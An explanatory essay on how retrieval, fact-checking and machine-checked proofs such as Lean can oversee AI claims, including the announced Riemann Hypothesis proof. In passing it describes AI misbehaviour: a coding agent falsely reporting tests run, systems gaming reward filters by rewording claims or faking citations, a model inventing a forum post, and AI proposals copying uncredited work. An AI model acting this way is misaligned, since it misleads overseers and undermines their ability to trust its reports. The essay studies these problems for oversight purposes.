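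Human fact-checkers can refute new claims. Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. In only 20 cases did they find evidence that ruled out the claim itself. In 49, they traced the claim to its origin and showed that the origin didn't support it or wasn't credible. One claim held that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Articles rarely report that a vaccine won't kill sharks, so the fact-checkers challenged the underlying assumption that the vaccines contained an ingredient taken from sharks.

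A checker can use the same approach on an AI system by asking for its reasons and examining them. But refuting a bad reason only leaves a claim unsupported, and it may still be true.

### What verifiers do when the evidence is missing

Verifiers vary widely in whether they return "not enough information" when they should, depending on who built them and how. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* used 718 claims that experts had settled in specialist databases but that a quick search may not resolve. The hardest were 85 claims about long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei. Without search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to answer 95% of these and got the remaining 5% right. After reading five retrieved abstracts for each claim, it declined 32%, got 13% right and got 55% wrong. FIRE, a verifier built around web search, got about 80% wrong.

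The researchers had removed claims that a model could answer from memory, which explains the low score without search but not all the errors that appeared after searching. On 406 molecular biology claims, they found that one cause was the model treating a claim as refuted when a few abstracts did not support it. The study's own system reduces errors by keeping a running record of the evidence and using a separate judge to decide when there is enough. On the nuclear claims, it got 52% right, declined 36%, and got 12% wrong.

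Other verifiers err in the opposite direction. Qiu and colleagues trained small verifiers on different kinds of "not enough information" example, then tested them on 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was on topic but insufficient. When those examples contained only a placeholder instead of evidence, the verifier recognised none of the 54 cases and labelled most of them "supported". Training with random, unrelated passages, similar to the method used in one version of the FEVER system, raised the figure to about 22%. Passages that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it raised it to 69%.

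Training can introduce the fault, and a capable model may not start with it. A larger general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handled such cases well until the researchers trained it on placeholders. Anyone choosing a verifier can learn little from a good published score on this label without knowing what the test examples looked like.

A false claim can also go undetected because part of it is well supported. Suppose a trial report states that a drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 65, and a claim repeats the figure correctly but applies it to all adults. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) built false claims of this kind from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. They kept the prominent facts intact but misstated how they relate. All eight commercial models they tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims. For charts,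 Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 92.5% to 87.7%.

Giving the models the relevant facts one by one did not consistently improve accuracy, but explaining how the facts combined helped on all three kinds of material. Stricter instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash reject more false claims but also more true ones. In *Matter-of-Fact*, supplying earlier papers had the same effect. The evidence in these tests contained enough to expose the error. But an AI system's new result will often combine well-documented parts in an undocumented way, and a verifier that checks only the familiar parts then has no grounds to reject the result.

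### People who do their own research

Replacing the automated verifier with a person and a search engine doesn't solve the problem. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answers, which they knew were usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes searching online without using other AI systems. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting them into a search engine, though the knowledge needed to work out the answers was available.

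GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without checking it. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the later participants, didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the argument. Liu and colleagues measured much the same mistake in models.

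The questions in this experiment had answers, so it shows how people search when evidence is hard to find. If no published source could confirm a claim, people could still find pages that agree with its background, and they would be less likely to find one that contradicts it. One possible remedy is to let people do their research before they see the AI system's answer. Ten further participants worked without any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to show whether working without an AI answer helps.

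## Does retrieval fail exactly where AI exceeds human knowledge?

Most of the claims in these tests already had answers, but people who supervise very capable AI systems may have to judge claims that nobody has settled. This suggests an argument against relying on retrieval to supervise them:

1. Retrieval confirms a claim only if an accessible source supports it.
2. Where an AI system exceeds human knowledge, the true claims that set it apart are in no source.
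3. A check that can confirm none of these claims cannot oversee them.

Therefore, retrieval fails exactly where people most need oversight.

The conclusion goes further than the premises because it assumes that AI most needs oversight where it exceeds human knowledge, which isn't obvious. Somebody needs to catch a coding agent that falsely reports having run its tests, even though the agent hasn't exceeded anyone's knowledge. The word "exactly" also suggests that retrieval works everywhere else, but retrieval can't confirm predictions or private facts either. Even so, the argument identifies a real problem, which is how a supervisor should handle a claim that no search can settle.

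### Penalise the claim or assume it is correct

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the problem in its discussion of how institutions might judge whether AI systems tell the truth. If a system understands a topic better than its evaluators and makes a claim they can't verify, they must either penalise the claim or assume it is correct. Penalising it deprives users of the system's better understanding, while assuming it is correct lets the system lie freely. Evans and colleagues saw this as a problem for the future, since in 2021 a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost every question.

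The choice matters even more in training, where verdicts become rewards that shape the system's later behavior. A strict verifier returns "not enough information" whether a system correctly reports the new compound's melting point as 214 °C or misreads it as 204 °C. Both reports receive the same reward, whatever value developers assign to that verdict, so the reward gives the system no incentive to read the thermometer correctly.

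Suppose developers reward an AI system with +1 for a claim that a source supports and −1 for a claim that a source contradicts or that has no source. The system then does best by repeating documented facts, and it loses a point for every discovery it reports, even a sound one. It may also learn to make new claims look documented, for instance by citing a paper about a related compound. Evans and colleagues note a similar problem with systems that answer by looking things up. Such a system avoids some falsehoods if it refuses every question that isn't close to one its source answers, but it also becomes less useful.

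Now suppose that a claim with no source scores +1. The system can then state any falsehood that no document contradicts, and it scores better by replacing checkable statements with uncheckable ones. The trial report might contradict "A 2019 trial found 12% fewer deaths", but there is no document to check "my analysis suggests 12% fewer deaths" against. If the people giving feedback also favour confident or welcome answers, the system will learn to make the unsourced claims they like best, even if nobody intends it. Evans and colleagues describe a system with limited ability to tell truth from falsehood, whose owner wants clicks. It produces deceptive headlines because those headlines score well.

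A reward of zero avoids both extremes but doesn't favour the correct melting point over the wrong one. Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfidence instead. A system could make almost any claim as long as it expressed suitable doubt and, perhaps, stated the consensus. This is better than the other options because users can learn of a discovery along with a warning that nobody has confirmed it. But a system may learn to attach warnings to everything, and the warning doesn't help users decide whether 214 °C is right. To reward accuracy on new results, developers need a check that scores 214 °C and 204 °C differently.

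### Refuting a claim and checking its premises

Retrieval can't confirm a claim without a source that supports it, but it can find documents that rule a claim out. Nobody may have stated a newly announced theorem before, but a published counterexample to one of its consequences is enough to reject it. Published work could already refute such a theorem, but the checker couldn't know that before searching.

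Checking the parts of a new claim that rest on published work is more widely useful. Suppose an AI system argues for a new result in ten steps, all of which must hold. Seven rest on published findings and three are new. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a checker finds and corrects every error in the seven steps that rest on published findings, only the three new steps remain in doubt, and the chance rises to 0.95³, or about 86%.

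New steps are probably less reliable than borrowed ones. If each new step has a 20% chance of being wrong, the argument has a 36% chance of holding before any checking (0.95⁷ × 0.8³), and checking the citable steps perfectly raises this only to 51%. The last column below shows the results of checking only the new steps, which would require a method other than retrieval.

| Error rate of each new step | No checking | Seven citable steps checked | Three new steps checked |
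|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 86% | 70% |
| 20% | 36% | 51% | 70% |

When all the steps are equally reliable, checking the seven citable ones helps more than checking the three new ones because there are more of them, but when the new steps are less reliable, checking those helps more. If an argument has n new steps and each is wrong with probability e, retrieval can't raise the argument's chance of holding above (1 − e)ⁿ.

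Real checkers are imperfect. One that caught only half the errors in the citable steps, and never rejected a correct step, would raise the chance from 60% to about 72% instead of 86%. But errors are probably not independent. A system that has misread none of its seven sources may well be more reliable on the new steps too, so a clean result is weak evidence that the steps the checker couldn't look up are also correct.

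Someone defending the argument would reply that an AI's argument with a 51% chance of holding is little better than a coin toss, and that all the remaining doubt is about the steps where the system went beyond its sources. This seems right. Retrieval can check most of an argument that is mostly borrowed, but it can't check the steps the system added.

The defender can also point out that using the literature to refute claims can lead a verifier to reject discoveries as well as errors. Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). A verifier that searched the literature the day before the disproof would have found only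 Erdős's conjecture, which contradicts the model's result. A careful verifier would have left the question open because a conjecture isn't a proof, but a less careful one would have rejected the correct result and cited Erdős as evidence.

### Finding out whether a claim is new

Searching the published record can also show that a supposedly new claim is old. In the best-known example, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems for the first time and had partial results on eleven others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted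 most of the posts.

The work was still impressive as a literature search. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe it in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For every problem the site listed as open, they gave GPT-5 the problem's page and told it to search for a solution despite the label. It found complete solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented solutions, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial ones.

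The papers it found show why people had missed them. One problem asks whether the set where a polynomial's absolute value is at most 1 always casts a shadow no longer than 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, relying on a 1959 paper in German, and even the published review of his paper doesn't mention it. A paper that settled another problem proved a more general result in different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question, so someone searching for the problem's wording would probably not have found it.

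These cases support the objection, because retrieval correctly removed ten claims from the list of discoveries. Confirming that a paper solves a problem is also much easier than finding the paper, so a person can check the machine's work. But a failed search doesn't prove that no solution has been published. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have since posted failed searches on the site, and Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution.

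The value of a soft certificate depends on how often apparent discoveries turn out to be old. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises entries on AI work on Erdős problems from a public wiki edited by mathematicians. In 57 or 61 cases, depending on the count, an AI system worked without significant human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In another 24 or 25, someone later found comparable earlier work. On either count, about three in ten apparently original results had a close precedent. The true share may be higher, since some of the other results may have precedents that nobody has found.

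Suppose 30% of apparently new results have a precedent and a search finds the precedent 70% of the time when there is one. After a failed search, the chance that a precedent exists falls to 0.09/0.79, or about 11%. A second search of the same quality would lower it to about 4%, but only if it still had a 70% chance of finding a precedent that the first search missed. Two searches with the same model and the same keywords tend to miss the same papers.

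Persistent human searchers can provide stronger evidence. An AI system solved Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026. A forum participant called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) treats this as good evidence that the solution was new, but acknowledges that nobody can rule out an earlier one. Liu recounts that Problem 397, from the same list, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

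### When a system repeats its sources without naming them

An AI system may present an old result as its own without anyone intending to deceive. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe such a case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They asked GPT-5 how many constraints a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. The model first defended a wrong answer and invented an online forum post to support it. After they challenged the answer, the model produced an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound. They then worked out that the bound was exact and thought they had answered a question they had been curious about for years.

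The researchers soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was the same as his, and the model appears to have reproduced it without identifying the source. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, without requesting a proof, it named Alon's paper and theorem. They already knew what they were looking for, but it is still worth asking a separate copy of an AI system whether a result is already known, without requesting a proof, before treating the system's proof as new.

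To find out how common such copying is, Gupta and Pruthi (*All That Glitters is Not Novel*, 2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the originals. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals, and earlier studies had showcased the other 14 as examples of AI-generated research. The experts judged that 18 documents (36%) copied a published method or borrowed substantially from a few papers without credit. The source papers' authors confirmed this for 12 documents (24%), including five of the 14 showcased examples. The other six remained unconfirmed, partly because some authors didn't reply.

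One showcased proposal matched a published method for measuring a language model's uncertainty step by step, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the earlier study, who had judged AI-written proposals more novel than human ones, hadn't noticed the match. They were rating novelty, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts were looking for a source.

The system that wrote the proposals also checked them for plagiarism by searching Semantic Scholar and comparing each proposal with the ten closest papers. This check removed only about 1% of proposals and passed every document that the experts later scored as a direct copy. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more trouble finding the source than recognising the copying. Given both the proposal and its source,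 each recognised the copying about 89% of the time, but when they had to find the source themselves through Semantic Scholar, they succeeded 69% and 51% of the time. The commercial checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar were tested on 36 of the proposals and detected none of the copying.

The 24% figure calls for some caution. The experts expected to find plagiarism, and in four cases researchers who wrote the source papers lowered a score by two or more points on a five-point scale. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, and people also borrow methods without credit. The proposals came from a 2024 model, and later models may copy less or disguise their copying better. All the disguised papers were plagiarised, so the results on them don't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag an original proposal.

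A system that repeats Alon's theorem hasn't exceeded human knowledge, so a defender of the argument could fairly call old results irrelevant to it. But a supervisor doesn't know in advance which claims are old, and a search that identifies even half of the old ones leaves more time and money to check the other claims. Retrieval can also fail well within the limits of human knowledge, as Gupta and Pruthi's detectors did on published work, which counts against the word "exactly" in the conclusion.

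### Three ways to exceed human knowledge

"Exceeds human knowledge" can mean that an AI system has more information than the person checking it, connects facts that nobody has read together, or discovers something that nobody knew. Only some of these meanings make it plausible that the system's distinctive true claims appear in no source.

An AI system can easily know more than a single person does, and this poses no special problem for retrieval. Most mathematicians didn't know that Pommerenke had answered Erdős's question, but his paper settles it for anyone who finds it and can follow the proof. An AI system that had read more widely than any living expert would often have a source for each of its claims, even though no human had seen all of those sources.

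The standard example of connecting separate facts predates modern AI. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb because of poor circulation, tend to have more viscous blood. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, and a small trial later found a benefit for one form of the condition. Both of the findings he combined were already published, so a checker with a good search engine could have verified them.

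However, no document reported that fish oil helped. The hypothesis also assumed that thinning the blood would relieve the symptoms, and retrieval couldn't confirm that, so a trial was needed. Swanson's case therefore shows that a new claim can rest mainly on published evidence, but also that combining published facts can create a step with no source.

A more recent case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a system of language-model agents that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying small virus-like pieces of DNA found in many species of bacteria. They had discovered, but not yet published, that these pieces spread so widely by attaching to tails made by different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In early 2025, the researchers asked the co-scientist how the pieces spread, and after about two days its top hypothesis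 matched their finding. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it could read his computer, and the company said no.

New Scientist later reported that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same laboratory, so its result was less independent than it first looked. That paper already described the DNA taking tails from phages, but the team then thought this happened only inside a cell that a phage had infected. The paper did not include the later finding that the DNA can also pick up tails outside the cell, including tails from phages that infect other species. The co-scientist's contribution was closer to Swanson's than to a discovery made without prior work. A checker with the 2023 paper could have verified most of the argument, but confirming the conclusion required the laboratory's unpublished experiments.

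The September 2026 dispute over the enzymes that Anthropic credited to Claude is harder to classify. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. The company credited Claude with recognising the pattern of repeats beside the enzyme's gene. Mario Rodríguez Mestre told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, that his group had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier. His group had also analysed the same 2022 viral RNA data that Claude used to support the finding.

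A thorough search before the announcement could therefore have found the enzyme but probably not the pattern, which Mestre's group had not published. The claim went beyond the published record, but some people already knew what it described. People who knew of earlier work came forward within days of the announcement and corrected the claim to novelty. Publicity can bring out unpublished knowledge that no search engine can find, but only after the claim has circulated.

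None of this establishes how Claude found the pattern. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. Even if so, the transcripts can't show whether something in its training had prepared it to look there. Anthropic's scientists also chose the five known examples of the enzyme type that the agents started with. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that it isn't unusual for different groups to reach the same finding. Liu reports that mathematicians raised similar questions when OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, suggesting that some key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

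*From Solvers to Research* describes a study in which an AI system worked through 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. After experts checked its answers, researchers classed 13 of the conjectures as resolved. Eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed new (Liu counts four). Retrieval could therefore confirm most of the successes.

The defender can reply that this balance is changing quickly. Liu says the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 were generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. His later entries include the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May, 722 manuscripts from an OpenAI model in October and, on 20 November, an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude's help. Some of these results may fail, and experts disagree about who deserves credit for others. But people can't look up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a supervisor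 who relies on sources will be able to confirm a shrinking share of what such systems produce. Distinguishing the three ways of exceeding human knowledge therefore narrows the argument but doesn't refute it.

### Filtering without confirming

A check can help oversee claims it can't confirm, so the remaining premise, that oversight requires confirmation, sets the standard too high. In the earlier example based on *Matter-of-Fact*, screening raised the share of true hypotheses from 10% to 24% without confirming any of them. Airport security similarly stops some weapons without confirming that any passenger has good intentions.

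Whether this counts as oversight depends on the next step. If it is an experiment, a wrong acceptance wastes some money and the experiment exposes the mistake. If it is giving patients a drug or releasing a system that can't be recalled, somebody has to accept the claim as true, and a 24% chance of being right is far too low.

The defender's stronger reply is that the filter's benefit was measured on claims that nobody had written to get past it. Suppose an AI system writes five versions of each claim and submits whichever one the filter accepts. The filter wrongly accepts 23% of false claims. If it judged each version independently, a false claim would get through 1 − 0.77⁵, or 73%, of the time, and nearly every true claim would get through too. With one true hypothesis in ten, the share of true claims among those accepted would fall from 24% to 13%, hardly better than the 10% without a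 filter.

Verdicts on five versions of one claim wouldn't be independent, so the damage would probably be smaller than if they were. But a system rewarded for passing the filter can learn over thousands of training examples which wording, citations and background facts make a claim acceptable. Rewarding unsourced claims creates the same problem. Developers should therefore keep the filter's verdicts out of the reward, and people should regularly test the filter on new claims whose truth they learn by other means.

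### AI-written papers as evidence

All these uses of retrieval depend on published documents providing independent evidence, but AI systems now write some of those documents. In 2021, Evans and colleagues expected AI to eventually generate most text on the web, which would make it harder to select accurate text for training or retrieval. Scientific papers have a further problem, because checkers treat agreement between papers as evidence that a result is right.

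Agreement between two papers is much weaker evidence when one derives from the other. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance of being true, and each independent paper reporting it multiplies the odds by 5. Two such papers raise the odds to 25 to 9, or about 74%. If the second paper only restates the first, the odds stay at 5 to 9, or about 36%, so a checker who counts both as independent will be much too confident.

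Press releases and careless review articles have long restated earlier work, but AI makes this easier to do and harder to notice. Gupta and Pruthi examined AI-generated proposals that restated published methods in new vocabulary without citing the originals. Carrying out one of those proposals would at least produce new data. But if someone had a model write up a plausible result without doing the work, a verifier might count the original paper and the restatement as two sources. Two papers written with the same model may also share its mistakes, even if neither copies the other.

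A system's error can also become a source that appears to confirm it. GPT-5 invented a forum post while defending its wrong answer on codes, and the two researchers could dismiss the post because it didn't exist. If somebody had posted the model's answer on that forum, a later search could have found it. The next verifier would then see a document supporting the claim, with no sign that it came from the kind of system being tested.

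OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts shows how quickly AI-written work can enter the record. Liu reports that the manuscripts named no human authors and that about half were unverified when they appeared. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking system he describes as his own group's work, found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts. He chose the comparison to illustrate what OSVerify can do and doesn't say how serious the mistakes were, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for the other 711. But a search on the day of release would have returned the flawed manuscripts alongside the sound ones.

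Human-written papers contain errors too, and curated collections need regular correction. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems assembled mainly with AI agents, dropped one problem because its answer was already in the literature. It dropped another, which a preprint had supposedly solved, because an audit found that the group constructed in the preprint had a symmetry it apparently should have lacked. Those errors were in the collection's records of which problems were open or solved, the kind of record people consult to decide whether a result is new.

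Checkers should trace each source back to the observation, calculation or proof behind it and count those instead of counting papers. For example, a verifier that finds five papers on the melting point of a compound should count how many laboratories melted a sample. Excluding AI-written papers would be the wrong remedy, even if checkers could identify them reliably, because it would discard any real measurements those papers report and keep human-written papers that add no evidence because they only repeat somebody else's conclusion.

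Date-limited retrieval can stop a verifier from finding copies of the claim. But it also excludes independent confirmation of a new result, such as a second laboratory's measurement, because that must also appear after the claim. A verifier that admits all later documents may mistake a repetition of the claim for a second measurement. To tell them apart, it has to check how each later paper got its result, which takes much more work than matching a claim to a passage.

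## Machine-checked proof

A checker can verify a mathematical claim without tracing sources, because a proof contains the evidence for its conclusion. Anyone who can follow the steps can accept a new theorem without trusting whoever wrote the proof. But referees miss errors, and some proofs are too long to read. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can use it to accept a theorem even from an AI system they have no reason to trust.

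Mathematicians needed proof-checking software before AI systems could prove anything interesting. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees examined the proof for four years and said they were only "99% sure" that it was correct. Hales then started a project to translate the proof into a formal language that a computer could check, which finished in 2014. The project took about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. AI systems can now do this kind of translation, and Hales reports that Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem generated 13 million lines of formal proof in 11 days.

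### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The part before `:=` gives the theorem's name and its formal statement, that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The part after it is the proof. `rfl`, short for reflexivity, means that both sides are the same once Lean unfolds the definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. The first rule turns the left side into n, so the two sides match and Lean accepts the proof.

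If the statement were 0 + n = n, Lean would reject the same proof. The statement is still true, but neither rule applies when n could be either zero or nonzero, so the proof needs induction instead. A rejection therefore means that this proof failed, but the claim may still be true.

Lean's kernel, a small core program, makes the final decision on a proof by accepting or rejecting each logical step. People and AI systems write longer proofs in shorthand, which a much larger program expands into full detail for the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. If Claude invents a step, or the larger program expands one wrongly, the kernel should reject the result. LambdaClass, in *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, calls this separation between producing and verifying a proof the de Bruijn criterion.

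Proofs may also use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal after a definition groups them together, so that 1/2 and 2/4, for example, are the same fraction. Anyone can add more axioms, including the theorem they want to prove, and the placeholder `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. Checkers therefore use Lean to list every axiom a theorem depends on.

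A proof checker can distinguish a correct proof from a faulty one even if nobody has published anything about the theorem. This gives developers who train AI systems a signal that retrieval can't provide for new results.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude.

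Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the archive's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and dates the start of serious work to 6 October. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he also acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Mint (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He therefore couldn't vouch for all of the proof from his own understanding.

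*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)* divides the argument into one hard estimate and a better-understood deduction from it. The estimate sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push those sums past the limit, so the estimate rules out such zeros. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either.

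Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks the same day. The table below summarises the results from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) and lists the problem each check guards against.

| Check | Problem it guards against | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | Missing or broken files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Assuming the conclusion | Only the three standard axioms |
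| Compare the files of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, with the official copies | An altered definition | Identical, byte for byte |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Steps that bypassed the kernel | No rejections |
| Run separately written checkers (nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean) | A bug in one kernel | All three accepted |
| Compare the theorems with a file that imports only Mathlib | Proving a different theorem under the same name | All five matched |

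Some runs were unfinished when Sutherland last updated this version of the log. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, had returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had helped write the proof, but he published the files and commands, so others can repeat the checks instead of taking his word for the results. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a large machine.

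On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported that dozens of other people had compiled the archive themselves and obtained the same exported proof. By then Lean's official kernel and con-ron had accepted it too. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. The communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

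On 23 November Alpöge withdrew a different claim, that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports had repeated it, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he called it a joke and apologised. The withdrawal didn't affect the Lean results, because no checker had used the written version.

Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, also made with Claude. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code and the more readable one about 300,000. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original archive, and the rest built the tools for it. Volunteers had tried to delete unused code automatically, but this removed only about 8% and left a version that didn't compile. Sernau's group expanded the definitions into one long proof, simplified it across the boundaries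 between files, and put it back into compact form, replacing some of the arguments as well. The compact version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. It proves the same five theorems from the same three axioms, and several kernels have accepted it.

Progress on a version that people can read has been slower. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an account of the main ideas, but the 265-page second version of that account still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that were prepared largely with the help of AI systems and that no one has fully reviewed. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation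 of the hypothesis from an estimate about primes, but does not derive the key arithmetic bound.

As of about 1 December, Root.cz reported complaints about terminology and technical details but no known serious error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so the listing doesn't mean that the institute doubts the proof.

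### What people still have to check

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means, which is called statement fidelity. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

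A misstatement that makes a theorem false is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. One that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets the condition, so the theorem holds automatically. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, even though that proof wouldn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

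It was unusually easy to check that the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis matched the original. Mathlib's one-line definition requires every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, except the negative even integers and 1, to have real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on this definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* the year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit himself. They also formalised established results about the same functions, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a badly wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have obstructed these proofs.

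The release also included a proof of what Alpöge called the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (GRH). Sutherland notes that "GRH" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Some mathematicians use the name for a broader conjecture, so a reader who sees only the abbreviation may think the proof covers more than it does.

Many theorems need far longer definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard reports that about 5,600 lines of AI-written code contain the crucial definitions, and that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against errors that leave a group off the list, because such errors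 would make the theorem false. But a faulty definition that admitted too many groups would make the theorem weaker than intended, and it could still be proved.

Mistakes like this can spread, because later theorems reuse earlier definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Sometimes the main theorem is missing altogether. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, though OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise.

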